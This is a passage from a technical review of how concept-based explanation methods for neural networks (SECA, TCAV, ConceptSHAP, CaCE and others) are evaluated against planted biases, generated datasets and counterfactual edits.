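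There are two plausible explanations. Soilis presents combinations as columns that the analyst can choose to include when building the table, alongside single things and attributes. If the team included them all, the search order differed from the one in the paper, and pairs could be tested without their parts passing a test first. Alternatively, the single concepts may have passed because the annotated sample wasn't balanced. A small imbalance would have been enough, since with 200 images, a city name recorded for 57 of 100 women and 43 of 100 men is significant at the 5% level.

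The difference matters for anyone who wants to use SECA on a network with unknown biases. If SECA tests every pair, it can find a combination of concepts that are useless individually, but it will also produce many more chance findings. The 0.2 cut-off limits these better than the significance test does. In a table of 78 concepts, about 600 two-concept rules would pass the 5% threshold by chance, but only about 6 of them would reach a V of 0.2 with 300 images, or about 56 with 200. If SECA tests only pairs of significant concepts, it will produce fewer chance findings, but then its success on D3 depended on luck with the sample or on irregularities in the maps.

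Rule mining avoids the problem differently. SECA's algorithm, Apriori, keeps or drops concepts based on how often they occur, regardless of whether they predict anything, so "city" and "hour" would both survive. Soilis says all three tools picked up the planted bias in all four stamped datasets, but he shows the outputs side by side only for D2, which doesn't require combining concepts.

### Could a method pass without using the network?

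Someone could have produced most of these results without running the network, by comparing the stamps with the sex of each pedestrian. They would have reported a V of 1.00 for "hour" in D1, 1.00 for "yellow" in D2 and 0.58 for each combination in D3 and D4. SECA compares concepts with the network's outputs rather than the true labels, but the networks are right about 99% of the time, so the outputs and labels are almost the same. A method that described only the data would have passed these tests by Balayn and colleagues' criteria, with slightly better scores than SECA.

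This is a serious weakness in the design. The scores partly address it, though Balayn and colleagues don't make this argument. Three rows in the table above have an implied value of 0 but a reported value well above it. In D4, for example, every yellow stamp includes a day and a year, and half of the yellow stamps are on women's images, so a purely descriptive method would give "yellow day AND yellow year" a score of 0, but SECA gave it 0.37.

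The likely reason is that the maps highlighted different parts of the stamp depending on its contents. They tended to highlight the time if the stamp included one and the date if it didn't, so annotators recorded "day" and "year" mostly for stamps without a time. The same pattern would explain "city AND day" in D3. Soilis noticed something related in D1, where the maps for women's images often missed the date altogether and highlighted the place where the time would be on a man's image. He inferred that the network had learned to check whether a time was there. Maps that merely traced conspicuous text would not show this pattern, so SECA's table does seem to carry some information about the network.

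It also makes the output harder to read. "Yellow day AND yellow year → male" is true only of what the maps highlighted and the annotators wrote down. It is false of the photographs themselves, since half of those with a yellow day and a yellow year show women. Negation is even harder to interpret, because "NOT hour" could mean that the image has no time on it, or that it has one and the map didn't highlight it. An auditor who read "NOT flashing light" in an explanation of the ambulance network would have to check the pictures to find out which.

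Paired networks like BAM's would have tested the objection directly. PA-100K also has age labels, so the team could have trained a second network to predict age from the same stamped images. If SECA had still ranked "yellow hour" first, its explanation would have described the stamps in the images rather than what the network used.

### Orientation, fish and vehicles

The other tests plant no text and are more like the biases found in real collections. In D5, SECA's strongest concepts for women were "hair" and "black hair", with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. For men, the strongest was "neck", in the same range, followed by "cheek", "jaw", "face" and "nose", as one would expect from a network that distinguishes backs from fronts. For the network trained on the original photographs, "hair" alone wasn't significant, and the best concepts were long hair for women and short hair for men.

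However, the reference answer is weaker than in the stamped datasets. Soilis reports 90.46% accuracy for the orientation network, so it got about one image in ten wrong even though orientation separated the sexes perfectly. Annotators also cannot draw a box around a person's orientation, so SECA can only list the body parts visible from each side, and a reader has to work out what they have in common.

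For the fish and vehicle tasks, the team changed the network and kept the kind of image the same. The fish task uses the lobster, great white shark and tench classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The vehicle task has ambulances and moving vans. Each task compared Inception V3 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the same network after further training on only the task's two or three classes. Balayn and colleagues expected this further training to make the network rely more on backgrounds, because sharks are nearly always in the sea, tench are usually in the hands of an angler near grass or trees, and lobsters are on plates.

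On the fish task, SECA's output shifted in this direction. "Grass" (0.58) and "trees" (0.47) appear in the list for the further-trained network but not in the original network's list. A method that described only the data would have given the same answer twice, so this is better evidence against the data-only objection than anything in D1 to D4. But the shift is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Balayn and colleagues write that SECA didn't identify water or plates as relevant for the original network, but their results list "water" at 0.60 and "white plate" at 0.31 for that network, compared with 0.70 for "water" and 0.35 for "plate" after further training. In both networks, the animals' bodies scored highest.

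On the vehicle task, the explanation hardly shifted towards backgrounds. After further training, the top concept was "light", at 0.61, and the only background concept in the list was "road", at 0.32. Perhaps the network didn't come to rely on backgrounds, or perhaps it did and SECA failed to detect it. Yang and Kim removed the backgrounds and measured the accuracy, but nobody did that here, so we can't tell which is true.

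In the vehicle results for the original network, Balayn and colleagues report that stripes without a flashing light are associated with vans (V = 0.44), although stripes in general are associated with ambulances (V = 0.50). This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the list. If stripes without a light favoured vans, stripes with a light would have to favour ambulances strongly enough to outweigh them. That would require a V above 0.7, but the highest in the list is 0.50. The reported direction is probably wrong, as it was in D1.

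### The comparison with ACE

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, which returns unnamed groups of image fragments. They named the groups themselves, keeping a concept if at least five of the ten example fragments showed it. Most of what they could recognise was colour. ACE gave "white or light grey" and "white or beige" for the further-trained fish network, and "dark grey hair or shirt" for women in D5. SECA's "green grass" and "neck" are much easier to act on, since someone fixing the training data can look for photographs without grass.

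The comparison is less informative about which method is more faithful. Balayn and colleagues criticize ACE because many of its concepts, such as wheels, occur in both ambulances and vans. But the original network has to choose among 1,000 classes, and a black tyre is good evidence that a picture shows a vehicle rather than a fish, so ACE may well have been right that the network relies on tyres. Cramér's V can't reveal this because it measures only what separates the classes in the table. SECA also counts how often each concept occurs in each class, which can reveal shared concepts but doesn't score them.

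The paper also doesn't report ACE's results on the four stamped datasets, where the reference answer is clearest. ACE doesn't return logical combinations, so it was very unlikely to succeed on D3 or D4. TCAV would have been a more interesting comparison there. Balayn and colleagues left it out because its users have to supply the concepts and example images. That is easy in a planted-bias test, because the experimenter knows the concepts and can print "yellow date and time" on as many example images as TCAV needs.

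### How many images people have to annotate

SECA's main requirement is human labour, and Balayn and colleagues studied how far they could reduce it. They annotated 800 images for each task and used 400 of them to produce a reference list of concepts. Then they drew smaller samples, starting at 20 images, and measured how much of the reference list SECA recovered from each. They repeated this ten times.

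SECA needed only about 100 images to recover concepts with a V above 0.4. With 200 images it recovered at least 90% of the concepts above 0.2, and with 300 nearly all of them. On the fish task, the average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300. Concepts below 0.2 were detected inconsistently however many images the team added, which is the reason for the 0.2 cut-off. The team had expected harder tasks to need more images but found little difference among the three tasks, none of which has more than three classes.

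These figures show that SECA's results are consistent, but if the saliency maps were systematically wrong about a network, 300 images would produce the same wrong list every time. For the fish result, the study does make it unlikely that the choice of sample explains why grass and trees appeared in only one list.

The level of detail in the annotations can change which concept ranks highest. In the fish task, the separate parts of a shark scored about 0.65 or less, below the background concepts at 0.74. When Balayn and colleagues joined the parts with OR, "shark" scored 0.83, above the background. An auditor asking whether the network relies more on the shark or on the sea would get opposite answers from the same table, depending on whether the shark's parts are scored separately or together. Balayn and colleagues also recommend querying the merged concepts, which is good advice for any method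 that ranks concepts.

In the planted-bias tests, the authors did the annotation themselves. Soilis explains that each dataset had a single annotator to keep the vocabulary consistent, and accepts that this brings in the annotator's own biases. The annotators also knew what had been planted. Someone who knows that the time matters in D4 may be quicker to write "minute" next to a blurred highlight than someone who doesn't.

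Balayn and colleagues tested SECA with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, three for each image, and report the results for the fish task. The workers' annotations produced the expected concepts of water, grass, trees and plates. However, only 48% of the concepts from these annotations matched the researchers' list, and they covered 61% of it. Much of the disagreement came from wording. The researchers wrote "shellfish" where the workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp", and the software classified a lobster's antenna as network equipment. The workers were sometimes more precise than the researchers and distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin. Repeating the test on the stamped images would have been a useful check, since people unfamiliar with the experiment would have had no reason to look for the time.

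### Completeness and reuse

Balayn and colleagues say that, without an exact ground truth, they could not fully evaluate whether SECA's explanations are complete. With a planted bias, researchers know one item that the explanation should include but not the others, which is why "shirt" in D2 is so hard to interpret. Balayn and colleagues also acknowledge that they used few tasks and datasets.

Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) present their test scenarios as a benchmark, which suggests that others should use them, but there is little sign that anyone has. They link to the code on a companion page and offer the data there on request. The *seca* entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of research software shows no stars or forks for the Delft group's copy of the code, and TU Delft's page for the paper lists 14 citations. These low counts don't rule out reuse.

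The nearest thing to a successor is a thesis from the same university, Nawar's *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation* (2023). Its system also has people annotate saliency maps, then compares what the network has learned with what people think it should have learned. According to TU Delft's summary of the thesis, the system identified biases injected into the models, but the summary doesn't list the datasets used. D1 to D4 would be fairly easy to rebuild, because Soilis published the cropped photographs and the stamps are only text.

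## Generating the data so that every concept is known

A bias planted in photographs provides a reference answer for the planted concept only, which is why nobody could say whether "shirt" in D2 was a mistake. A program that draws the images from scratch can provide one for every concept, because it records each concept as it draws, and nobody has to annotate anything. The experimenter writes the rule that turns concepts into labels, so she can require an AND or an exclusive-or and knows which concepts are irrelevant. She can make two concepts independent or correlate them as strongly as she likes. She can also produce thousands of pairs of images that differ in only one concept, which is very hard to do with photographs. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that BAM's use of real images makes it hard to establish how its concepts relate to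 the classes or how similar the concepts are to each other.

### Fifteen shapes, of which five matter

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, generated a dataset of this kind to test a new method for discovering concepts. There are 15 kinds of shape, such as a cross, and a simulated coin flip decides whether each one appears in an image. The program chooses colours and positions at random. Each image has 15 yes-or-no labels, and all of them depend only on the first five shapes. If z₁ means "shape 1 is present", and so on, some of the rules are:

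- label 1: NOT (z₁ AND z₃) OR z₄
- label 3: (z₂ AND z₃) OR (z₄ AND z₅)
- label 7: (z₂ AND z₃) XOR z₅
- label 9: z₃
- label 11: NOT (z₃ OR z₅)

(Labels 4 and 13 have the same rule, z₂ XOR z₃, so there are really 14 rules.)

Yeh and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 48,000 of these images, and it reached an accuracy of 0.999. Since the coin flips are independent, the other ten shapes, the colours and the positions carry no information about the labels. A network this accurate must therefore use the five relevant shapes, and a faithful list of concepts should contain only those five.

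### Measuring whether a list of concepts is complete

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh and colleagues propose a completeness score to detect this.

1. Split the network at some layer. The lower part turns an image into activations, and the upper part turns activations into an output.
2. For each patch of the image, take the dot product of its activations with each concept's vector, and set small values to zero. These numbers are the concept scores.
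3. Train a small extra network, g, to convert the concept scores back into activations. The upper part of the original network then produces an output from them, without any change to its weights.
4. Compare the resulting accuracy with that of the intact network:

η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

Suppose the ambulance classifier is right 90% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time. If predictions from the concept scores alone are right 80% of the time, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

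Keeping the upper part fixed ties the score to the network under study, but less closely than it seems, because g has 500 hidden units and learns from the correct labels, so it can do some of the classifying itself. A high score shows that the concepts carry enough information for the task, but doesn't prove that the network uses that information in the same way. In their later review, Yeh and colleagues point out that even scores along a random direction carry some predictive information.

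Their discovery method trains the concept vectors together with g to maximise completeness. Two further terms in the objective pull each vector towards the image patches most similar to it and push the vectors apart, so that people are more likely to recognise a single thing in each.

### ConceptSHAP and two concepts that matter only together

Completeness describes a whole set of concepts. To divide the credit among them, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time in a random order. A concept's ConceptSHAP score is the average rise in completeness at the moment it joins:

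sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where m is the number of concepts and the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts.

Take the exclusive-or classifier again, where an ambulance has a cross sign or a flashing light but not both, and each appears independently in half the images. Since neither concept is informative alone, the completeness values are:

| Concepts known | Completeness |
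|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| cross | 0 |
| light | 0 |
| cross and light | 1 |

The cross adds nothing if it joins first, and it adds 1 if it joins second. Both orders are equally likely, so

s(cross) = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½,

and the light also gets ½. If we add "blue sky" to the list, it gets 0, because it never raises the completeness of any set. The scores add up to the completeness of the full list, and concepts that contribute identically get identical scores. These three properties and a fourth, additivity, together determine the formula uniquely.

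However, the scores don't show how the concepts combine. Suppose the rule is "cross AND light" instead. A quarter of the images are now ambulances, so someone who always answers "van" is right 75% of the time. Knowing only about the cross doesn't improve on this, because an image without a cross is always a van and an image with one is equally likely to be a van or an ambulance. If the formula uses this 75% as the accuracy of guessing, the completeness values are again 0, 0, 0 and 1, and each concept gets ½. "Cross OR light" gives the same result. An auditor with these scores would know that both concepts matter equally, but not whether an ambulance needs both, at least one or exactly one.

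ConceptSHAP also doesn't measure how far a concept moves the output. Yeh and colleagues applied their method to a film review classifier and found four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97. One corresponded to harsh criticism ("worst", "awful"), and another to milder negative phrasing ("not", "doesn't"). Appending harsh phrases to the test reviews lowered the classifier's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while appending milder ones lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsh one misses, which would make it more useful for prediction even though it has less effect on a typical review.

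The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of sets doubles with every added concept. Yeh and colleagues had 53 concepts for photographs of animals, which form about nine quadrillion sets, so they estimated the scores by regression.

### Which shapes the methods found

The discovered concepts are unnamed vectors, so Yeh and colleagues had to match them with the true shapes, which they did in two ways. The automatic way treats each vector as a detector. It finds the patch in each image most similar to the vector, checks whether the similarity exceeds a threshold, and measures how often the result matches the presence or absence of a given shape. The alignment score is the average agreement over the five relevant shapes, using the best vector for each. Every shape appears in half the images, so a useless vector would score about 0.5.

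The other way was a study with 20 graduate students. For each vector, a student saw the ten patches most similar to it and chose the shape that appeared most often from the list of 15. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method. The comparison included two versions of ACE, k-means clustering (which groups similar patches) and principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which activations vary most).

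| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the majority (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal components | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |

The third column shows the risk of judging explanations by how clear they look. Students agreed almost perfectly on what ACE's concepts showed, but the concepts covered only about three of the five relevant shapes. The other methods sometimes returned the same shape twice or a shape unrelated to the labels. With photographs, a reader could not have noticed the second error.

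The new method had some advantages in this comparison. Every method had to return exactly five concepts, a number the experimenters knew only because they had designed the problem. The new method also learns from the labels, while k-means and principal components use only the activations. Its perfect score shows that it works when its assumptions hold, but its lead over the other methods might be smaller on a problem that someone else designed.

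The test is also less demanding than the labelling rules would allow. The labels depend on ANDs, ORs and exclusive-ors, but a method passes by listing the right five shapes, without identifying how they combine. Balayn and colleagues controlled far less of their data, but SECA had to identify which parts of a stamp went together.

### Rules that need one object or several

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) tested whether saliency maps get worse when a network has to consider several objects at once. Its benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images with up to three white objects: a letter, a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes 12 kinds of image.

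Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar trained networks on seven labelling rules. Two involve a single object, for example "1 if there is a large box, otherwise 0". A third requires both a large box and a small box. The remaining four are conditional. In one, the label depends on whether there is a small box when there is a large box, and on the letter when there is no large box. They compare this to a classifier of baseball bats that relies on the glove when a hitter is in the picture and on the bat otherwise.

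Before testing any maps, the researchers checked what the networks had learned. The single-object networks classified every unseen image correctly, and the others were at least 90% accurate on every kind of image. The researchers also compared images that differed in one object to confirm which objects affected the output. This gave them a reference answer for each kind of image. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its credit fell on the relevant objects.

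On the single-object rules, most methods met this standard on average. The exceptions included the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the method SECA uses. The measure penalises credit scattered over the empty background, which SECA's annotators would probably ignore, so SmoothGrad's result is less of a problem for SECA than it seems. Even the better methods gave some credit to irrelevant objects in the picture.

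Every method's average score fell on the rules with several objects. Only one method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded on all kinds of image under any of these five rules, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. Images with a large box and the letter B were especially difficult under the conditional rule described above. The large box makes the letter irrelevant in these images, but most methods gave the letter more credit than the box.

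Integrated gradients was one of the best methods in the comparison, but its maps highlighted practically every object in the image under all seven rules. This is the most damaging result for multi-concept questions, because a reader who didn't already know the rule could not have worked it out from the maps.

Part of the difficulty may be that a map can't highlight a missing object. When an image has a large box but no small one, the conditional rule gives the label 0 because the small box is missing. SECA's maps sometimes highlighted the place where a missing time would have been, but SMERF's boxes have no fixed place.

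Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar found the same drop with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16. This suggests that the drop did not arise simply because the networks for the harder rules had more layers and more training images. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the networks remained 93% to 99% accurate, but each method's score on its worst kind of image was far below the threshold, even for the single-object rules. They therefore regard the scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on what to expect from real images.

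The choice of task can still distort the results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used simple custom tasks to re-examine sanity checks that several saliency methods had failed, and they argue that the tasks, rather than the methods, may have caused some of the failures. The same could be true of SMERF, although a drop that appears with several networks and backgrounds is harder to dismiss.

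### Unfamiliar animals for human readers

An explanation also has to work for its readers, which is hard to test with photographs because people interpret them using what they already know. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, mention an earlier study in which some participants started reasoning about horse-riding equipment. They also worry that a dog pasted into a bamboo forest, as in BAM, would confuse people. Their generator instead draws two unfamiliar abstract animals, called Peaky and Stretchy. Each is made of eight blocks, with four forming a spine and two forming a pair of arms at each end. One pair of arms is always in the same place, while the other is further in for Peaky and further out for Stretchy.

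The experimenter can link any other property to the class, such as the animal's colour, its rotation, the roundness of its blocks or the background. She can also make a bias conditional, for example so that colour predicts the class only for animals rotated beyond a certain angle. The arm positions of the two classes overlap slightly, so a network can't classify every animal by its arms alone, and using the planted biases as well can improve its accuracy.

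Schuessler and colleagues planted a colour bias and a rotation bias and asked 30 people what the network had learned. The participants saw only a grid of 150 images arranged by the network's output, without saliency maps or concept scores. Of these participants, 83% correctly said that the network used the arms, 47% identified the rotation bias and 43% identified the colour bias. Most also rejected two false hypotheses (90% and 83%).

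These figures are meant as a baseline. An explanation method is useful here only if it helps more people find the biases than looking at sorted examples does. Many studies of explanations lack such a comparison. With 30 participants, though, 43% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so showing a clear improvement would require a large advantage or a larger study. The paper also reports no test in which the team changed only the colour or only the rotation and measured the network's response. The team infers the network's reliance on these features from how the data were built.

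### Concepts that share an object

In the shapes dataset of Yeh and colleagues, each object represents one concept, but real objects have several properties at once, and these often occur together. Nicolson and colleagues built a generator called Elements to study how this affects CAVs. Every object in Elements has a colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and the texture can be shifted. To recognise a class such as "striped triangles", a network has to detect stripes and a triangle in the same object, since an image could contain a plain triangle and a striped square.

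Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D shapes. Speed matters because each new association between concepts requires a new dataset and a new network.

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a generated dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, triangles are the only red shapes, but they can also have other colours. In the third, red and triangle occur only together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

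They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" in the first two versions. In the first, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, as they should. In the second, "red" also scored high, although the label doesn't depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" is misleading and reflects the overlap between the two CAVs.

Elements also revealed an error unrelated to planted associations. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, even though shape concepts were detectable at each layer with over 93% accuracy. An auditor who tested only one of these layers would have reached a conclusion that depended on which layer they chose.

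### A known rule is still a fact about the data

A labelling rule determines which labels are correct, but a network can produce the same labels in a different way, in which case the rule is the wrong reference answer for evaluating explanations of that network.

The result for "red" shows how this can happen. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of those correctly. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably doesn't use red. The result does rule out a network that requires red, which would miss the blue and green triangles. But a network that detects striped objects that are either triangular or red would also recognise every striped triangle. Every red object in the training data is a triangle, so training would not have penalised this rule. If the network learned it, the high score for "red" would be correct rather than a false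 positive.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish these two networks, but the experimenter can tell them apart by generating red striped squares, which the training data never contained, and counting how often each network classifies them as striped triangles. She can do the same for every other combination of colour and shape in a few minutes. To run this test with photographs of ambulances, she would have to find or fake hundreds of pictures of very rare vehicles.

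Making the concepts independent avoids much of the problem. In the shapes dataset, no irrelevant concept predicts any label, so a network cannot rely on one in place of the relevant concepts. Studying shortcuts requires correlating two concepts, which removes this protection.

Even with independent objects, a network may use a property that the experimenter didn't think of as a concept. For example, if the letter and the small box together cover less area than the large box, a network could follow SMERF's rule "1 if there is a large box" by measuring how much white the image contains. It would be right on all 12 kinds of image, and removing the letter would never change its answer. But the letter's white pixels would still count towards the total, so a faithful map would give them some credit, and SMERF would count that as an error. An image of scattered white dots would expose such a network.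 The experimenter can easily generate one, but only if she thinks of this possibility.

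## Measuring reliance by intervention

Generating red striped squares is a good test because it shows how the network itself responds when the input changes. There is a strong case for taking every reference answer from measurements like this, because an auditor wants to know which concepts would change a classifier's output. An intervention measures that directly, while she can only infer it from planted links and labelling rules.

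Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give an example where this inference fails. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour and gave the same prediction for two images that differed only in colour. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. An experimenter who planted the colour link without checking whether the network used it would have counted that score as a success.

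Networks trained on the same images can also differ in what they rely on. Goyal and colleagues used a dataset of handwritten digits whose colours were linked to their classes, and found that colour tended to affect a deep network more than a simple one with two convolutional layers. A reference answer based on the images alone therefore can't be right for both networks.

### The causal concept effect

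The causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output for the class of interest, and E is an average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else alone. If exact edits are possible, the experimenter makes two versions of each image, one with the concept and one without, and averages the differences in output.

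Goyal and colleagues compare this with a simpler measure, ConExp, which drops the interventions:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

This is the average output for images that happen to contain the concept, minus the average for those that don't. The two measures can differ a lot when concepts are correlated. Suppose an ambulance classifier starts from a score of 0.05, adds 0.8 for a cross sign and adds 0.1 for a blue sky, and an auditor has these 100 photographs:

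| Photograph shows | Number | Ambulance score |
|---|---|---|
| cross and blue sky | 40 | 0.95 |
| cross only | 10 | 0.85 |
| blue sky only | 10 | 0.15 |
| neither | 40 | 0.05 |

Repainting the sky changes every score by 0.1, so the causal effect of blue sky is 0.1. But the 50 photographs with a blue sky have an average score of 0.79, and the other 50 have an average of 0.21, so ConExp is 0.58. The extra 0.48 comes from the cross, which has a causal effect of 0.8 and appears in 80% of the blue-sky photographs and 20% of the others (0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48). ConExp for the cross is 0.86. ConExp therefore makes the sky look about two-thirds as important as the cross, although the sky's causal effect is one-eighth as large.

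To compare the measures on real networks, Goyal and colleagues built training sets with different amounts of bias and trained a classifier on each. In one series they varied the colours of the bars. In another they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, much as Yang and Kim had done with dogs. They chose scenes that are easy to confuse because, with more distinct scenes, the classifiers learned to ignore the object.

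| Training set (share with the concept in each class) | CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% red | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 98% and 2% red | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, 60% and 40% with object | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, 99% and 50% with object | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Scenes, 95% and 5% with object | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
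| Scenes, 99% and 1% with object | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that ConExp and TCAV overestimate the concept's importance. For ConExp this is clearly right. For TCAV the comparison of sizes is a little unfair, because a TCAV score was never an estimate of how far the output moves. Apart from one tie, TCAV ranks the networks in each series correctly. Its most serious error is in the first row, where it scores colour at 0.76 for a network that ignores colour. (On TCAV's original scale an irrelevant concept scores about 0.5, but Goyal and colleagues report zero for colour in a balanced dataset, so they may have rescaled it.)

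### Birds with removable parts

Bars have only one property worth changing besides their orientation. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead uses rendered artificial birds with five removable parts: beak (4 versions), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and tail (9). These allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as the species that a network has to recognise. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. To measure how important the beak is in an image, the experimenter renders the same bird without it and records how much the network's score for the species falls.

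A network trained only on images of complete birds might change its output when the beak is missing only because the image is unfamiliar. Hesse and colleagues therefore also included incomplete birds in the training set. For those images, they counted every species that fits the remaining parts as correct.

Hesse and colleagues score explanations on three dimensions, each from 0 to 1. Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the ranking measured by removing them, and a score of 0.5 means the two are unrelated. For completeness, keeping only the parts that the explanation marks as important should preserve the prediction, removing them should change it, and they should include enough parts to identify the species. An opposing measure penalises explanations that also include parts or background objects whose removal lowers the model's score by less than 5%. For contrastivity,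 they pick two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. An explanation of the model's score for either species should highlight the pair that species shares with the bird.

Every explanation method was weak on correctness across 24 combinations of network and method. The methods tended to find the important areas but could not rank them reliably by importance. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Scores were consistently higher for VGG16 than for ResNet-50, and the order of the methods changed from network to network, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

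BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, got the highest overall score. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a map of separate contributions suits BagNet because the network processes the pixels more independently. ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pointing to similar-looking patches in the training images, did poorly. Of 1,000 patches it matched, only 510 touched the same kind of part in both pictures, and about a quarter touched no part of the bird.

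### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) used paid workers to edit restaurant reviews, because no renderer can change a single concept in a text. The workers started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and rewrote each one so that a single aspect of the meal changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or not mentioned. In a toy example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and a worker might be asked to rewrite it so that the lobster is terrible. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers checked the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

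Abraham and colleagues then trained language models to predict the star rating. For a review x and its edited version x′, the effect of the edit on a model N is N(x′) − N(x), an individual version of the causal concept effect. An explanation method E has to predict this effect without seeing x′. Its error is the average distance between prediction and measurement:

error(E) = average of Dist(N(x′) − N(x), E(x, c′)),

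where c′ is the new value of the aspect. Because N outputs a score for each star rating, both quantities are lists of numbers. Abraham and colleagues use three distances, which compare the direction of the two effects, their size, or both.

The effects on the model's predictions were close to the effects on human ratings for some aspects but not others. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Someone who used the human ratings as the reference answer would have underestimated how much BERT depends on service.

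Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including TCAV, ConExp and ConceptSHAP, against a simple baseline. The baseline predicts the effect of making the food terrible by finding another real review whose four aspects match those of the edited version, running the model on it, and subtracting the model's output for the original review. The other review may describe a different restaurant in entirely different words, but the baseline was still the best method overall at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. Only INLP and S-Learner equalled it on any of the three distances. INLP removes a concept from the model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they use. S-Learner fits a simple regression from the four aspects to the model's output.

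The better-known methods did badly, but they were given less information than the baseline. The baseline is given the aspect that will change and its new value, along with estimates of all four aspects from a separate classifier. The version of TCAV in the comparison is given only the aspect, so for a given review it returns the same answer whether the food becomes excellent or goes unmentioned, and that answer can't be right for both. The comparison does show that these methods are poor at predicting the effect of a specific change, which is often what a user wants from an explanation.

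### Letting a language model write both versions

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) criticises CEBaB for its short, simple texts, its four loosely related concepts and its reliance on human editors. An editor can only guess what a restaurant reviewer would have written after a better meal. LIBERTy instead generates each text from a causal model, so the alternative version is well defined.

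1. Draw a graph showing which concepts influence which, and write an equation with a random term for each concept.
2. Draw the random terms, compute the concepts, and give them to a language model along with a template and a persona. The language model writes the text.
3. Change one concept, keep every random term, the template and the persona, and recompute the concepts that depend on it.
4. Have the language model write the text again. It always picks its most likely next word, so chance plays no part.

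Toker and colleagues call the result a structural counterfactual. They built three datasets this way, for detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. They added a second measure, order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation puts the effects of two changes in the right order. Suppose adding a cross raises the ambulance score by 0.8 and a blue sky raises it by 0.1. A method that returns 12 and 3 has a large error by CEBaB's standard but is order-faithful. Order-faithfulness is a fairer test for methods such as TCAV, whose scores have their own scale.

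In tests with five models, matching methods, which resemble CEBaB's baseline, performed best overall. They look for an existing text that is similar but has the other value of the concept, and they worked best when a model trained on the same dataset measured the similarity. Even these methods left considerable room for improvement. Without any explanation method, the measurements also showed that some large language models, including GPT-4o, hardly changed their outputs when a demographic concept such as race changed, perhaps because developers train them to reduce bias.

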